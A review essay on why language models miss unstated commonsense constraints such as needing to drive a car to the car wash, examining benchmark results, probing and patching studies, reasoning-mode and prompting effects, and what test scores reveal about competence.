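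This argument rests on a doubtful inference from what training rewards to what a model can learn. Predicting how a story about an overturned plate continues is easier after working out that the food falls, so training on prediction can reward a model for representing physical events. Philip himself saw "faint flickers of proto-world modeling" in the models of 2024, when the best one scored 27% on SimpleBench. Later models have caught up with the human average, but they have also had other kinds of training, so their progress doesn't show that predicting words was enough.

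A model that answers "two" to the plate question could still have learned that food falls off an overturned plate. It may have treated the question as a puzzle about tomatoes. Asking what happens to a carrot when someone turns its plate over would help show whether the model lacks the fact or didn't use it, but Philip doesn't report trying this.

Other researchers have asked models directly about the fact they missed. The models in Wu and colleagues' test usually corrected themselves when asked, but they had already noticed the problem once. When a model answered the car wash question wrongly, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed all 20 trials without a system prompt, then corrected itself in 95% of them. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question. A model that gave way to any challenge would also have changed its answer, so "Are you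 sure?" would have been a fairer test.

Some wrong answers are better evidence because they include the supposedly missing fact. Jo estimates that about one in ten stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One told the user to walk there and then drive through the wash bay.

Models do worst on presence constraints, which supports the missing-fact explanation, because people rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash but often write about opening hours and what shops repair. However, models would also do worst on these constraints if they knew the car had to be there but gave more weight to the short distance, and this explanation fits their replies to direct questions better.

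Models also do better when the scenario states the constraint. Li and colleagues added a clause to each scenario, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models, which missed fewer constraints to begin with, gained at most 7. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as that the couch has a light grey cover, made almost no difference, so the improvement came from what the relevant clause said.

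### Why models miscount letters

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and replaces each one with an identification number. If it splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers, neither of which shows that the first piece contains one *r* and the second contains two. To count the *r*s, the model must have learned from other text how each piece is spelled. Philip left letter-counting questions out of SimpleBench because he considered them a "cheap trick" that exploits a model's inability to see letters.

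*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested letter counting in open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word.

Datta and colleagues then found that they could predict the right count from the models' internal numbers in the early and middle stages of processing, even for words they hadn't used to find the pattern. In the last stages, a few components lowered the probability of the right answer. They conclude that these models often compute the correct count and then suppress it. If so, even the standard example of an input problem is partly a failure to use information the models already have.

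A simpler explanation for some of the suppression is that a component always favours "1". This would lower the probability of the right answer on the two-thirds of prompts where that answer was 2 or 3, whether or not the model had counted anything. The models tested are also much smaller than today's leading ones. The car wash question doesn't depend on spelling, so tokenization can't explain why models fail it.

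### What models miss in pictures

Visual mistakes are a larger problem for current models. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. Even if every other error fell on a text-only prompt, models would still have been about twice as likely to fail a prompt with an image. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps less with visual errors. We would expect this if models miss details in the image, because thinking longer about which mugs are steaming won't help a model that hasn't detected the steam.

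*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, an October 2026 test from Scale AI and Elorian, tests visual perception together with everyday inference. Guo, Gu and colleagues wrote 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped chasing a bus. They rejected any question that a sharp close-up would answer immediately.

Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs' leaderboard now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error. When the researchers removed the images and videos, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it could answer few of the questions from the wording alone.

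Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failed answers. They attributed 53% to perception errors, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction someone is facing. In another 41%, models failed to infer something the image implies but doesn't show, and in only 5% did they reason incorrectly from correct facts.

The line between seeing and inferring is uncertain, however. The 41% includes cases in which the model missed a decisive visual cue, which make up 21% of all failures. These are arguably errors of perception, and counting them that way would raise perception's share to 74%. *HumanSightBench*, a November 2026 test of visual tasks that people find easy, more cautiously treats failures as evidence of a gap in ability but not of its cause.

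Models did better when agent software let them use tools to re-examine the material over many steps. Guo and colleagues tested four combinations of model and agent software. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across all four combinations, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, so the models could evidently use some of the cues they had first overlooked.

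Looking again with the tools did not help models judge depth. They wrongly concluded that two objects were lined up in space because they overlapped in the flat image 102 times without the tools and 101 times with them. These errors come closest to the missing model of the physical world that Philip describes. But on questions about what is within reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, so Astra's weakness in spatial judgement is not a limit that all such models share.

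### How researchers look inside a model

The car wash question has no image and doesn't depend on spelling, so neither input problem applies. Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers to find out whether they encode the constraint before the model answers. A model processes a prompt in a series of stages called layers, about 40 in a medium-sized model. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer revises. The final token's last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next word.

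A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the prompt from a hidden state. Researchers collect hidden states from many prompts for which they already know the answer, such as whether a constraint applies. They then look for a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

w · h + b

positive for a hidden state *h* when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Finally, they test the formula on prompts they had set aside.

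*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, but researchers can read every number in a language model exactly. In one example, a probe on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B predicted with 94% accuracy whether statements were true.

An accurate probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information or that the probe has found the intended property. *GRADE* (2026) notes that hidden states also reflect irrelevant features, such as a prompt's length and style. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a probe's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with a control. If the probe distinguishes two sets of prompts, one necessary control is the best classifier that uses only surface differences between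 them.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Researchers save a hidden state while the model processes one prompt, the "donor", and use it to replace the hidden state at the same layer while the model processes a second prompt, the "recipient". For instance, Datta and colleagues saved hidden states from a prompt about the number of *a*'s in "apple" and inserted them while the model processed the same prompt about "ada". If inserting one makes the model favour 1 over 2, that hidden state contains something that influences the count.

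### Probing and patching two models

In August 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman used both methods to study hidden constraints. They concluded that failures on these questions are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". In their view, a model represents the constraint internally but doesn't reliably use it when deciding. They tested the behaviour of 14 models but examined the internal workings of only two, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

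Their four conditions included knowledge, symmetry and routing. For knowledge, a probe had to tell active versions of the questions from removed ones. For symmetry, it had to be about equally accurate on both. For routing, its output had to correlate with how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the tempting one.

For repair, they took the donor hidden state from a prompt that stated the constraint. To count as a repair, inserting it had to push the model towards the right answer when the constraint was active and have little effect when the constraint was removed. They measured this push in nats (natural-log units), each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

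| Condition | Required | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: probe accuracy | above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: difference in accuracy | within 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing: correlation at the probe's best layer | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Routing: highest correlation at any layer | 0.30 | 0.242 | 0.302 |
| Repair: effect on active versions | above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
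| Repair: effect on removed versions | within 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The paper defines a model as having the routing problem if it meets the conditions for knowledge, symmetry and repair but not the one for routing. Qwen3-14B fits that definition. The paper calls GPT-OSS-20B the "textbook routing failure", but that model doesn't fit the definition because patching had no effect on it.

The paper also states that both models' highest correlations are below 0.30, but GPT-OSS-20B's is 0.302. This error matters less than the failed repair test because the excess is tiny and picking the highest of 25 layers tends to inflate the value.

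The correlation may also be the wrong test. The probe's output should be high when the constraint is active and low when it is removed, but a model that used the constraint perfectly would favour the right answer in both versions. If the calculation combined the two versions, the correlation for such a model could be close to zero, and the model would wrongly appear to have a routing problem. Comparing the probe's output with the model's preference for driving would avoid this, because that preference should rise when the constraint applies and fall when it doesn't.

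### What did the probes detect?

The probes learned to distinguish active versions from removed ones, which differ in wording as well as in whether the constraint applies. The 100 scenarios come from HOB, the earlier benchmark, in which turning an active version into its removed version takes about 18 word changes on average. Li, Krishnan and Padman call these scenarios CORE100, but they are not the validated pairs of CORE-100.

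If CORE100's pairs differ in similar ways, a probe could separate them by topic or length. A model will represent whether the user wants a car wash or a gift card, because that is in the prompt. A probe could succeed by detecting this difference, without detecting any unstated requirement, such as having to take the car to the car wash.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested each probe on scenarios it had not learned from, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising that "gift card" meant the removed version. But removed versions might still share other features, such as lighter objects or smaller errands. The symmetry condition doesn't rule out a probe that relies on such features, since it could be equally accurate on both versions.

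The study doesn't report how well a classifier could do from the words alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes this kind of check, comparing its probes with classifiers based on the prompts' words and on numerical summaries of their sentences. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which found information about cause and effect that was missing from models' yes-or-no answers, also used controls with matched wording.

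The accuracy at different layers suggests that wording accounts for much of the result. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's accuracy rose from 56% at the first layer to 82% two layers later, and never exceeded 88%. The model has had little opportunity by that point to combine the user's goal with what that goal requires. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy reached 80% by layer 3 and then climbed gradually to 94.5% at layer 27. The later gain is better evidence that the model works out the constraint, although later layers might only represent the topic more clearly.

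CORE-100's closely matched pairs would allow a stricter test. Li and colleagues call probing and patching on such pairs "a natural next step".

### Does the constraint reach the answer?

The patching result for Qwen3-14B is more persuasive than the probe results because it shows an effect on the answer. Patching raised the model's average score on active versions from the equivalent of about four-to-one odds in favour of the right answer to about 2,400 to one. If the patch had merely copied the donor prompt's answer, the removed versions should also have swung strongly towards that answer, which is wrong for them, but they moved only slightly.

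But the average doesn't show how many wrong answers the patch corrected. Qwen3-14B already favoured the right answer on average, so some of the gain could have come from making correct answers more certain. Li, Krishnan and Padman mention a control with shuffled donors but report no results for it. That control would test whether a hidden state from an unrelated scenario works just as well. If it did, the patch would not be supplying the specific constraint.

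GPT-OSS-20B's lack of response to patching is harder to interpret. The probe may have detected wording instead of the constraint, or the model may use the constraint at another layer or token. Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers at once might work even though patching one did not.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also found it easier to extract information from a model than to make the model act on it. The study tested Qwen 2.5 7B on short medical cases written by physicians. Given one hazardous case and one benign one, a probe ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's written replies identified only 45.1% of the hazards. Attempts to correct these errors by intervening in the model's internal workings failed.

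The paper describes the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss half the hazards because it warns only when the danger is extreme. So the gap doesn't show that the information failed to reach the reply.

There is direct evidence that the constraint can affect GPT-OSS-20B's answers. When Li, Krishnan and Padman stated the constraint in a sentence of the prompt, the model's accuracy on active versions rose from 76.5% to 94.1%, which removed three-quarters of its errors. Qwen3-14B improved by about the same amount. A neutral sentence of similar length lowered both models' accuracy to 69.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The same information had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B when supplied as a patch.

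Even an unstated constraint seems to affect a model's answer, though often too weakly to change it. In Li and colleagues' distance experiment, the car wash errand moved both models' answers towards driving, but not enough to outweigh a short distance. Some of that shift may come from the mere mention of a car. Still, these results fit poorly with the term "routing", which suggests a connection that either works or doesn't.

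## Does longer reasoning or a better prompt remove the failures?

Many wrong answers to the car wash question look like snap judgements, and people often correct them when they slow down. If models fail for the same reason, they should make fewer mistakes when they reason for longer or when prompted to list what the task requires.

So far, there is only weak evidence that longer reasoning or a better prompt removes the failures. On BrainBench, reasoning mode removed about one error in eight in English but added errors in Chinese. In the best-controlled test of prompts, only one of twelve comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. Stating the missing fact in the prompt works much better than telling a model to look for it.

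### What the snap-answer account predicts

Writing out the steps lets a model add the unstated fact before it chooses an answer. If models fail because they answer too soon, reasoning mode should help most on questions that seem to have an obvious answer.

If extra reasoning fixes the failure, it should help on both versions of a paired question. A model that works out what the errand requires will recommend driving to the car wash for a wash and walking there for a gift card. If extra reasoning only makes the model more cautious, the model will do better on the wash question and worse on the gift card question.

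Extra reasoning could also make no difference. If a model starts from the distance, its additional steps may cover fuel and parking but omit the fact that the car itself has to make the trip.

### Reasoning mode on BrainBench

Tang ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning mode, in English and in Chinese.

| | Without reasoning mode | With reasoning mode | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
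| GPT-5.4, English | 70.7% | 74.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 77.3% | 80.3% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 70.7% | 65.7% | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chinese | 83.3% | 80.0% | −3.3 |

In English, GPT-5.4 answered ten more of the 300 questions correctly with reasoning mode, and Claude answered nine more. Averaged over the two languages, reasoning mode changed each model's score by less than one point. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rerunning the test could change a score by a few points.

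Changes in single categories are much larger but less reliable, because each category score rests on about 15 answers to five questions, so one answer moves it by 6.7 points. In English, Claude gained 33 points (five answers) on "pragmatic/social intent", which includes recognising sarcasm and indirect requests, while GPT-5.4 lost 27 points (four answers) on "naive physics error". Claude's five answers could come from two questions. These are also the largest gain and loss in 40 comparisons, and with that many, some large swings are likely by chance.

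Tang calls the losses an "overthinking paradox", in which a model's first intuition is right but further reasoning leads it to a wrong answer. The larger losses came in different categories for the two models. Claude lost 20 points on "semantic scope trick", but GPT-5.4 gained 13 points there. Tang lists the changes for twelve categories, and no category fell by more than one answer in both models. The gains were a little more consistent, because both models improved by at least 20 points on social intent and on questions that contain their own answer.

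On presence constraints, the category closest to the car wash question, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right with reasoning mode and Claude got one fewer. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction.

The comparison may also understate the effect of reasoning. Tang let the models reply freely, so a model without reasoning mode could still write out reasoning steps before answering.

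### Where longer reasoning does help

Longer reasoning helps more clearly on tasks that a model can break into small written steps. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved text and symbolic tasks far more than visual ones. Two rule-following categories, manipulating symbols by a fixed rule and obeying strict instructions about format or forbidden content, account for 21 of the 57 text-only families. A model can check these rules one at a time because the prompt states them.

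Hidden constraints are different because the model must first detect that there is something to check. Few of the exam's prompts test common sense, so the overall benefit on text is weak evidence of a benefit on questions like the car wash one.

The question about Alice's brothers and sisters is better evidence that longer reasoning helps. On its newer versions, o1-preview and o3-mini did far better than the largest models without a reasoning mode. But the two groups of models also differed in their training, and DeepSeek R1 did less well even though it reasoned at length.

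### Prompts that ask for the requirements

The most striking result for a prompt is still Jo's. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation and the task first raised its score on the car wash question from 0 to 17 out of 20. The true rate with that prompt could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and even 62% would be a large improvement.

Jo tested one question, and the right answer was always to drive. The prompt may have made Claude account for the need to bring the car, or it may have made Claude more likely to answer "drive" whether or not the car was needed. Testing a gift card version of the question would have shown which.

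Li and colleagues ran a test of that kind on the 100 validated pairs of CORE-100. They preregistered it, which means that they fixed the analysis before seeing the results. Four models answered both versions of each question after one of three instructions:

- think step by step before giving a final answer;
- list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be accomplished;
- break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires.

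Li and colleagues measured the change in selectivity, or p_A − p_R. They compared three prompts across four models, for twelve comparisons in total. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, so they used a stricter threshold.

| | Step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
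| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | **+0.041** |

Only the result in bold passed the stricter threshold. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.88, mainly because it missed fewer constraints. The same prompt seemed to hurt GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than it helped R1, but that result did not pass. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect on any model.

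GPT-5.4's results are particularly strong evidence against the idea that models only need a reminder to look for necessary conditions. It got about 59 of 700 answers wrong on the active versions, all on presence constraints. If a reminder were enough, an instruction to list the necessary conditions should have fixed these errors, but it corrected only about three. The instruction also led to a 4.9-point increase in how often GPT-5.4 applied constraints that were absent.

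A fourth prompt did considerable damage without lowering ordinary accuracy. It told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, and to ask whether its answer would still accomplish the goal. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the active versions barely changed, but it gave the cautious answer 31 percentage points more often on the removed versions, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

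CORE-100's answer format may have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning. The test requires a model to put its choice, A or B, on the first line of the reply. A model that follows this format without a separate reasoning phase has to choose before it writes its list of conditions, so the list can't affect the choice. DeepSeek R1 always reasons before it answers, and it had both the one reliable gain and the largest loss. Jo's prompt had Claude describe the situation and the task before deciding. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are therefore weaker evidence against the benefit of reasoning than they first appear.

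### How a prompt can look like a fix

Li and colleagues had earlier used HOB, their larger and less closely matched set of 500 prompts, to test the instruction to list conditions. A model got credit for a prompt only if all ten of its answers were correct.

| | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
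| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

The prompt raised the totals in the first column for both GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, but Llama got worse at the questions where a hidden constraint applied. Its total rose because it gave the cautious answer less often when no constraint applied.

The prompt may still have improved Llama's performance, although Li and colleagues treat its total as misleading, and it is misleading about what changed. Llama gained about three times as much on the removed versions as it lost on the active ones, so the average of the two rose from 47.7% to 57.6%. Whether users benefit depends on which mistake harms them more. However, HOB's grades are least reliable for removed versions, and Li and colleagues did not test the prompts on Llama with CORE-100.

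GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, so separating them isn't enough to reveal a problem. Only the validated pairs give reason to doubt the prompt, because GPT-5.4 became slightly less selective on them. Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to any one cause, since the two benchmarks differ in their pairs, format and scoring. The format is a plausible cause, because HOB accepted free-form replies, which let GPT-5.4 write its list before giving any advice.

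### Does reasoning make models apply constraints everywhere?

Li, Krishnan and Padman reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. They gave four models reasoning budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens and tested them on versions of the HOB scenarios with and without the constraint. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 89% where the constraint applied but fell sharply where it didn't.

| | Removed versions, original test | Removed versions, reasoning test |
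|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | −2% to 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 17% to 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 19% to 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 17% to 20% |

If these figures are right, a model in reasoning mode would nearly always tell someone to drive to the car wash, even for a gift card. One reason to doubt them is the negative accuracy, which is impossible. A stronger reason is the last row, for DeepSeek R1. This model reasons before every answer, and according to the paper's appendix, the budget setting has no effect on it. Both columns therefore describe the same model working in the same way, but its accuracy differs by more than 55 points, so something other than reasoning must have changed between the tests.

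The grader could be responsible. According to the appendix, Qwen3-32B graded every answer using the prompt from the earlier HOB study, but the paper doesn't print the constraint text given to the grader. If the reasoning test gave it the active version's constraint, while the original test gave it HOB's note that there was no constraint, the grader would have marked many good answers wrong.

The grader check on CORE-100 suggests that error would be large enough to explain the whole conflict. This explanation is unconfirmed, and the two studies also used different questions and graders. But where a program read the answers, DeepSeek R1 was right on 88% of removed versions, and telling it to think step by step lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points. In the August study, the same kind of instruction lowered accuracy by 57 points.

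Li, Krishnan and Padman also argue that reasoning harms performance by making models mention the constraint whether or not it applies. They counted a mention whenever a reply shared at least two content words with the description of the constraint. By that rule, "Walk to the car wash, since you don't need the car" could count as a mention, because it contains "car" and "wash". A high rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that a model treated the constraint as applicable.

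The finding that larger reasoning budgets made no difference is also limited. Claude's minimum budget is 1,024 tokens, so its two smallest settings were identical, and GPT-5.4 had only three levels of effort. A budget also sets only a maximum, so a model that needs a few hundred tokens for a two-sentence question will do the same thing whether it may use 4,000 or 16,000.

The claim that reasoning makes models apply constraints almost everywhere is therefore unreliable. Li and colleagues left every model at its default setting on CORE-100, so it is still unknown whether turning on reasoning mode makes a model more or less selective.

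### Can training fix the problem?

Moving to a newer model has helped more than turning on reasoning mode. On BrainBench, GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o, about nine times what GPT-5.4 gained from reasoning. OpenAI changed many things between those models, so the difference doesn't show which kind of training helped, or whether the newer model's training data included similar questions.

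A direct test would be to train a model on hidden-constraint questions and then measure what it learned. Li, Krishnan and Padman name fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) as untested remedies. They predict that methods that change only what a model writes in its reasoning will make it more cautious but not more selective. This prediction rests on their doubtful results for versions of the questions with the constraint removed.

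Related experiments suggest that training on examples would help with similar questions more than with new ones. Adding examples where the shortcuts fail to the training data reduced the sentence-structure shortcuts that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found. But Llama 3.1 8B still did poorly on a close variant of the Alice question after training on the original. A model trained on car wash questions might likewise learn to answer ones about tyre shops and still miss that a trip to the pharmacy requires the prescription.

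If every training question has an active constraint, a model can score 100% by always choosing the cautious option. Adding an equal number of versions with the constraint removed would cut that strategy's score to 50%. Researchers could check whether the training carries over to a new kind of constraint by training on four of the five kinds and testing the model on both versions of the fifth.

### What a user can do now

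The best-supported advice is to state the relevant fact in the question. When Li and colleagues added a clause to CORE-100's scenarios that stated the requirement but not the answer, each of the ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

| | Right without the clause | Right with the clause | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 96.7% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 98.4% | 87% |
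| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 98.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 97.0% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 17% |

For GPT-5.4, the clause corrected far more mistakes than the instruction to list conditions. But a user who knows that the car must be at the car wash has no need to ask. The advice is more useful for facts that only the user has, such as how heavy the couch is or when the shop closes. Background details alone may not be enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking even when Jo's prompt included where the car was parked.

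A user who doesn't know the decisive fact can ask about the requirements separately, for example "What do I need to have with me at the tyre shop?" In Wu and colleagues' test of unworkable plans, direct questions like this corrected most failures and were more reliable than a general hint about feasibility. Those models had all noticed the problem once before, so the success rate on a new question may be lower.

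Asking the same question again is less useful. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer at least five times out of seven on 87.0% of CORE-100's prompts, and all seven times on 85.3%, so its mistakes were mostly consistent across runs. Switching models can help more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none of the presence constraints on which GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time. By comparison, none of the instructions in the preregistered test raised any model's overall accuracy on active versions by more than about three points.

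## What can a test score tell us about competence?

GPT-5.4 answered 91.6% of CORE-100's active versions correctly but got more than half of those about presence constraints wrong. The overall score doesn't prove that the model has common sense, nor do the errors on presence constraints prove that it lacks it, because inferring competence from performance requires more than a score.

The argument from a high score to competence needs three premises:

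- The questions are a fair sample of the situations that the ability covers.
- Nobody can answer them correctly without the ability.
- Whoever answers them correctly will also manage similar situations that the test left out.

Inferring from a model's failures that it lacks an ability requires the same kinds of premises as inferring from its successes that it has the ability. The questions must be a fair sample, the failures must be of a kind that only a lack of the ability would cause, and the model must also fail in similar situations.

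None of the commonsense tests described so far uses a random sample of the questions people ask in daily life. A score therefore shows how well a model answers questions like those on the test, and any broader claim about its competence needs separate evidence.

### Construct validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists call an ability like common sense a construct, meaning a quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct. Researchers can check whether the scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and agree less with those from tests of different abilities. If a commonsense test ranked models exactly as a spelling test did, it would probably be measuring something broader than common sense.

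*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure and how.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
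| Chose questions only by random sampling | 7.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for contested terms, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. These counts are approximate because, when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers gave no evidence that it is.

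The low figure for random sampling matters most for the first premise. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. It compares benchmarks that claim to do so to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but has rooms like "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall". GLUE's creators, for example, started this popular set of language tasks with about 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them partly by licensing and file format. The paper also points out that knowledge of the world is open-ended,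 unlike knowledge of a language, which is fairly self-contained.

A test can support a general conclusion without containing everything, however. Pollsters can describe a country's opinions by questioning a thousand people, because they know who lives there and can choose people at random. Nobody has a list of all the situations that call for common sense, so HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA had nothing comparable to sample from. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks instead. For common sense, one such task might be advising people on their errands.

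### Potemkin understanding

We trust exams for people even though they don't sample at random either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will give a wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one good question can reveal the misunderstanding.

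"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that no person with a wrong interpretation could answer all of them correctly. If a person's *f* matches *f\** on the keystone set, it matches everywhere.

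A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but its *f* differs from *f\** elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, supposedly façades with nothing behind them. For example, a model might correctly state the 5-7-5 syllable rule for haiku but accept any three-line poem about nature as one. Few people who can state the rule would make that mistake, so exam writers have no reason to check for it.

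Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. That condition is stronger than necessary, because an exam still works if models misunderstand concepts in strange ways, provided that those misunderstandings also lead to wrong answers. The exam fails only when a model can pass it with a wrong interpretation of the concept.

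"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. It asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to recognise examples of it, produce one, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

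The reported failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. The recognition rate is doubled so that a model guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models therefore got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both objections are fair. Without scores from people, we can't tell how unusual a 28% error rate is, particularly for psychological biases, where the examples were 40 Reddit posts labelled by hired experts. The post also halves all three error rates to undo the doubling, which makes the models look better at producing and editing than they were.

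Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address the worry about memorised definitions by also requiring correct answers to some recognition questions before treating a model as having passed the keystone. This raised later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time, if its errors were independent.

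The measure also counts every wrong answer as a misunderstanding. A poet who knows the rule for haiku can still miscount syllables, and a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but weaker evidence of how often the models misunderstood the concepts.

Newer models show a similar lack of transfer. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on CORE-100 but poorly on Wu and colleagues' test of unworkable plans. We might expect a person who is good at one task to be fairly good at the other, but nobody has given both tests to the same people.

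### What a test made of failures can show

Collections of failures need the same scrutiny as high scores. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions based on the kinds of elementary mistakes by models that people had posted about on social media. They included a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it had "Shock Value", meaning a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd. The exam therefore can't show that models' mistakes are usually absurd, because it excludes questions where a mistake would look ordinary.

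The rule about past mistakes is less strict than it sounds, because five models with four attempts each had 20 chances to make a mistake. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would still have had a 46% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.97²⁰). This helps explain how the top models could score 96% to 98% on questions that had each been answered wrong at least once.

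Tang also built BrainBench from known failures. To see how little a score on such a test implies about ordinary use, suppose that 1% of everyday questions contain a trap. A model gets 40% of the trap questions right and 99.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is:

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.989

The model scores 40% on a test made only of trap questions but about 99% in everyday use. If traps made up 10% of everyday questions, its everyday accuracy would be about 94%. The test score would be 40% in both cases, because the test doesn't measure how common traps are in everyday use.

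A random sample can mislead in the opposite direction by missing the model's weakness. If 1% of questions contain a trap, a sample of 100 will include none 37% of the time. But someone who asks 20 questions a day would meet a trap about every five days and get a wrong answer to one about every eight days.

Collecting failures is a reasonable way to find out which mistakes exist and whether newer models still make them. One wrong answer shows that a model can make a certain mistake, but not how often it does. Comparisons between models also need care, because choosing questions partly based on one model's mistakes puts that model at a disadvantage.

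### Comparing people and models under like conditions

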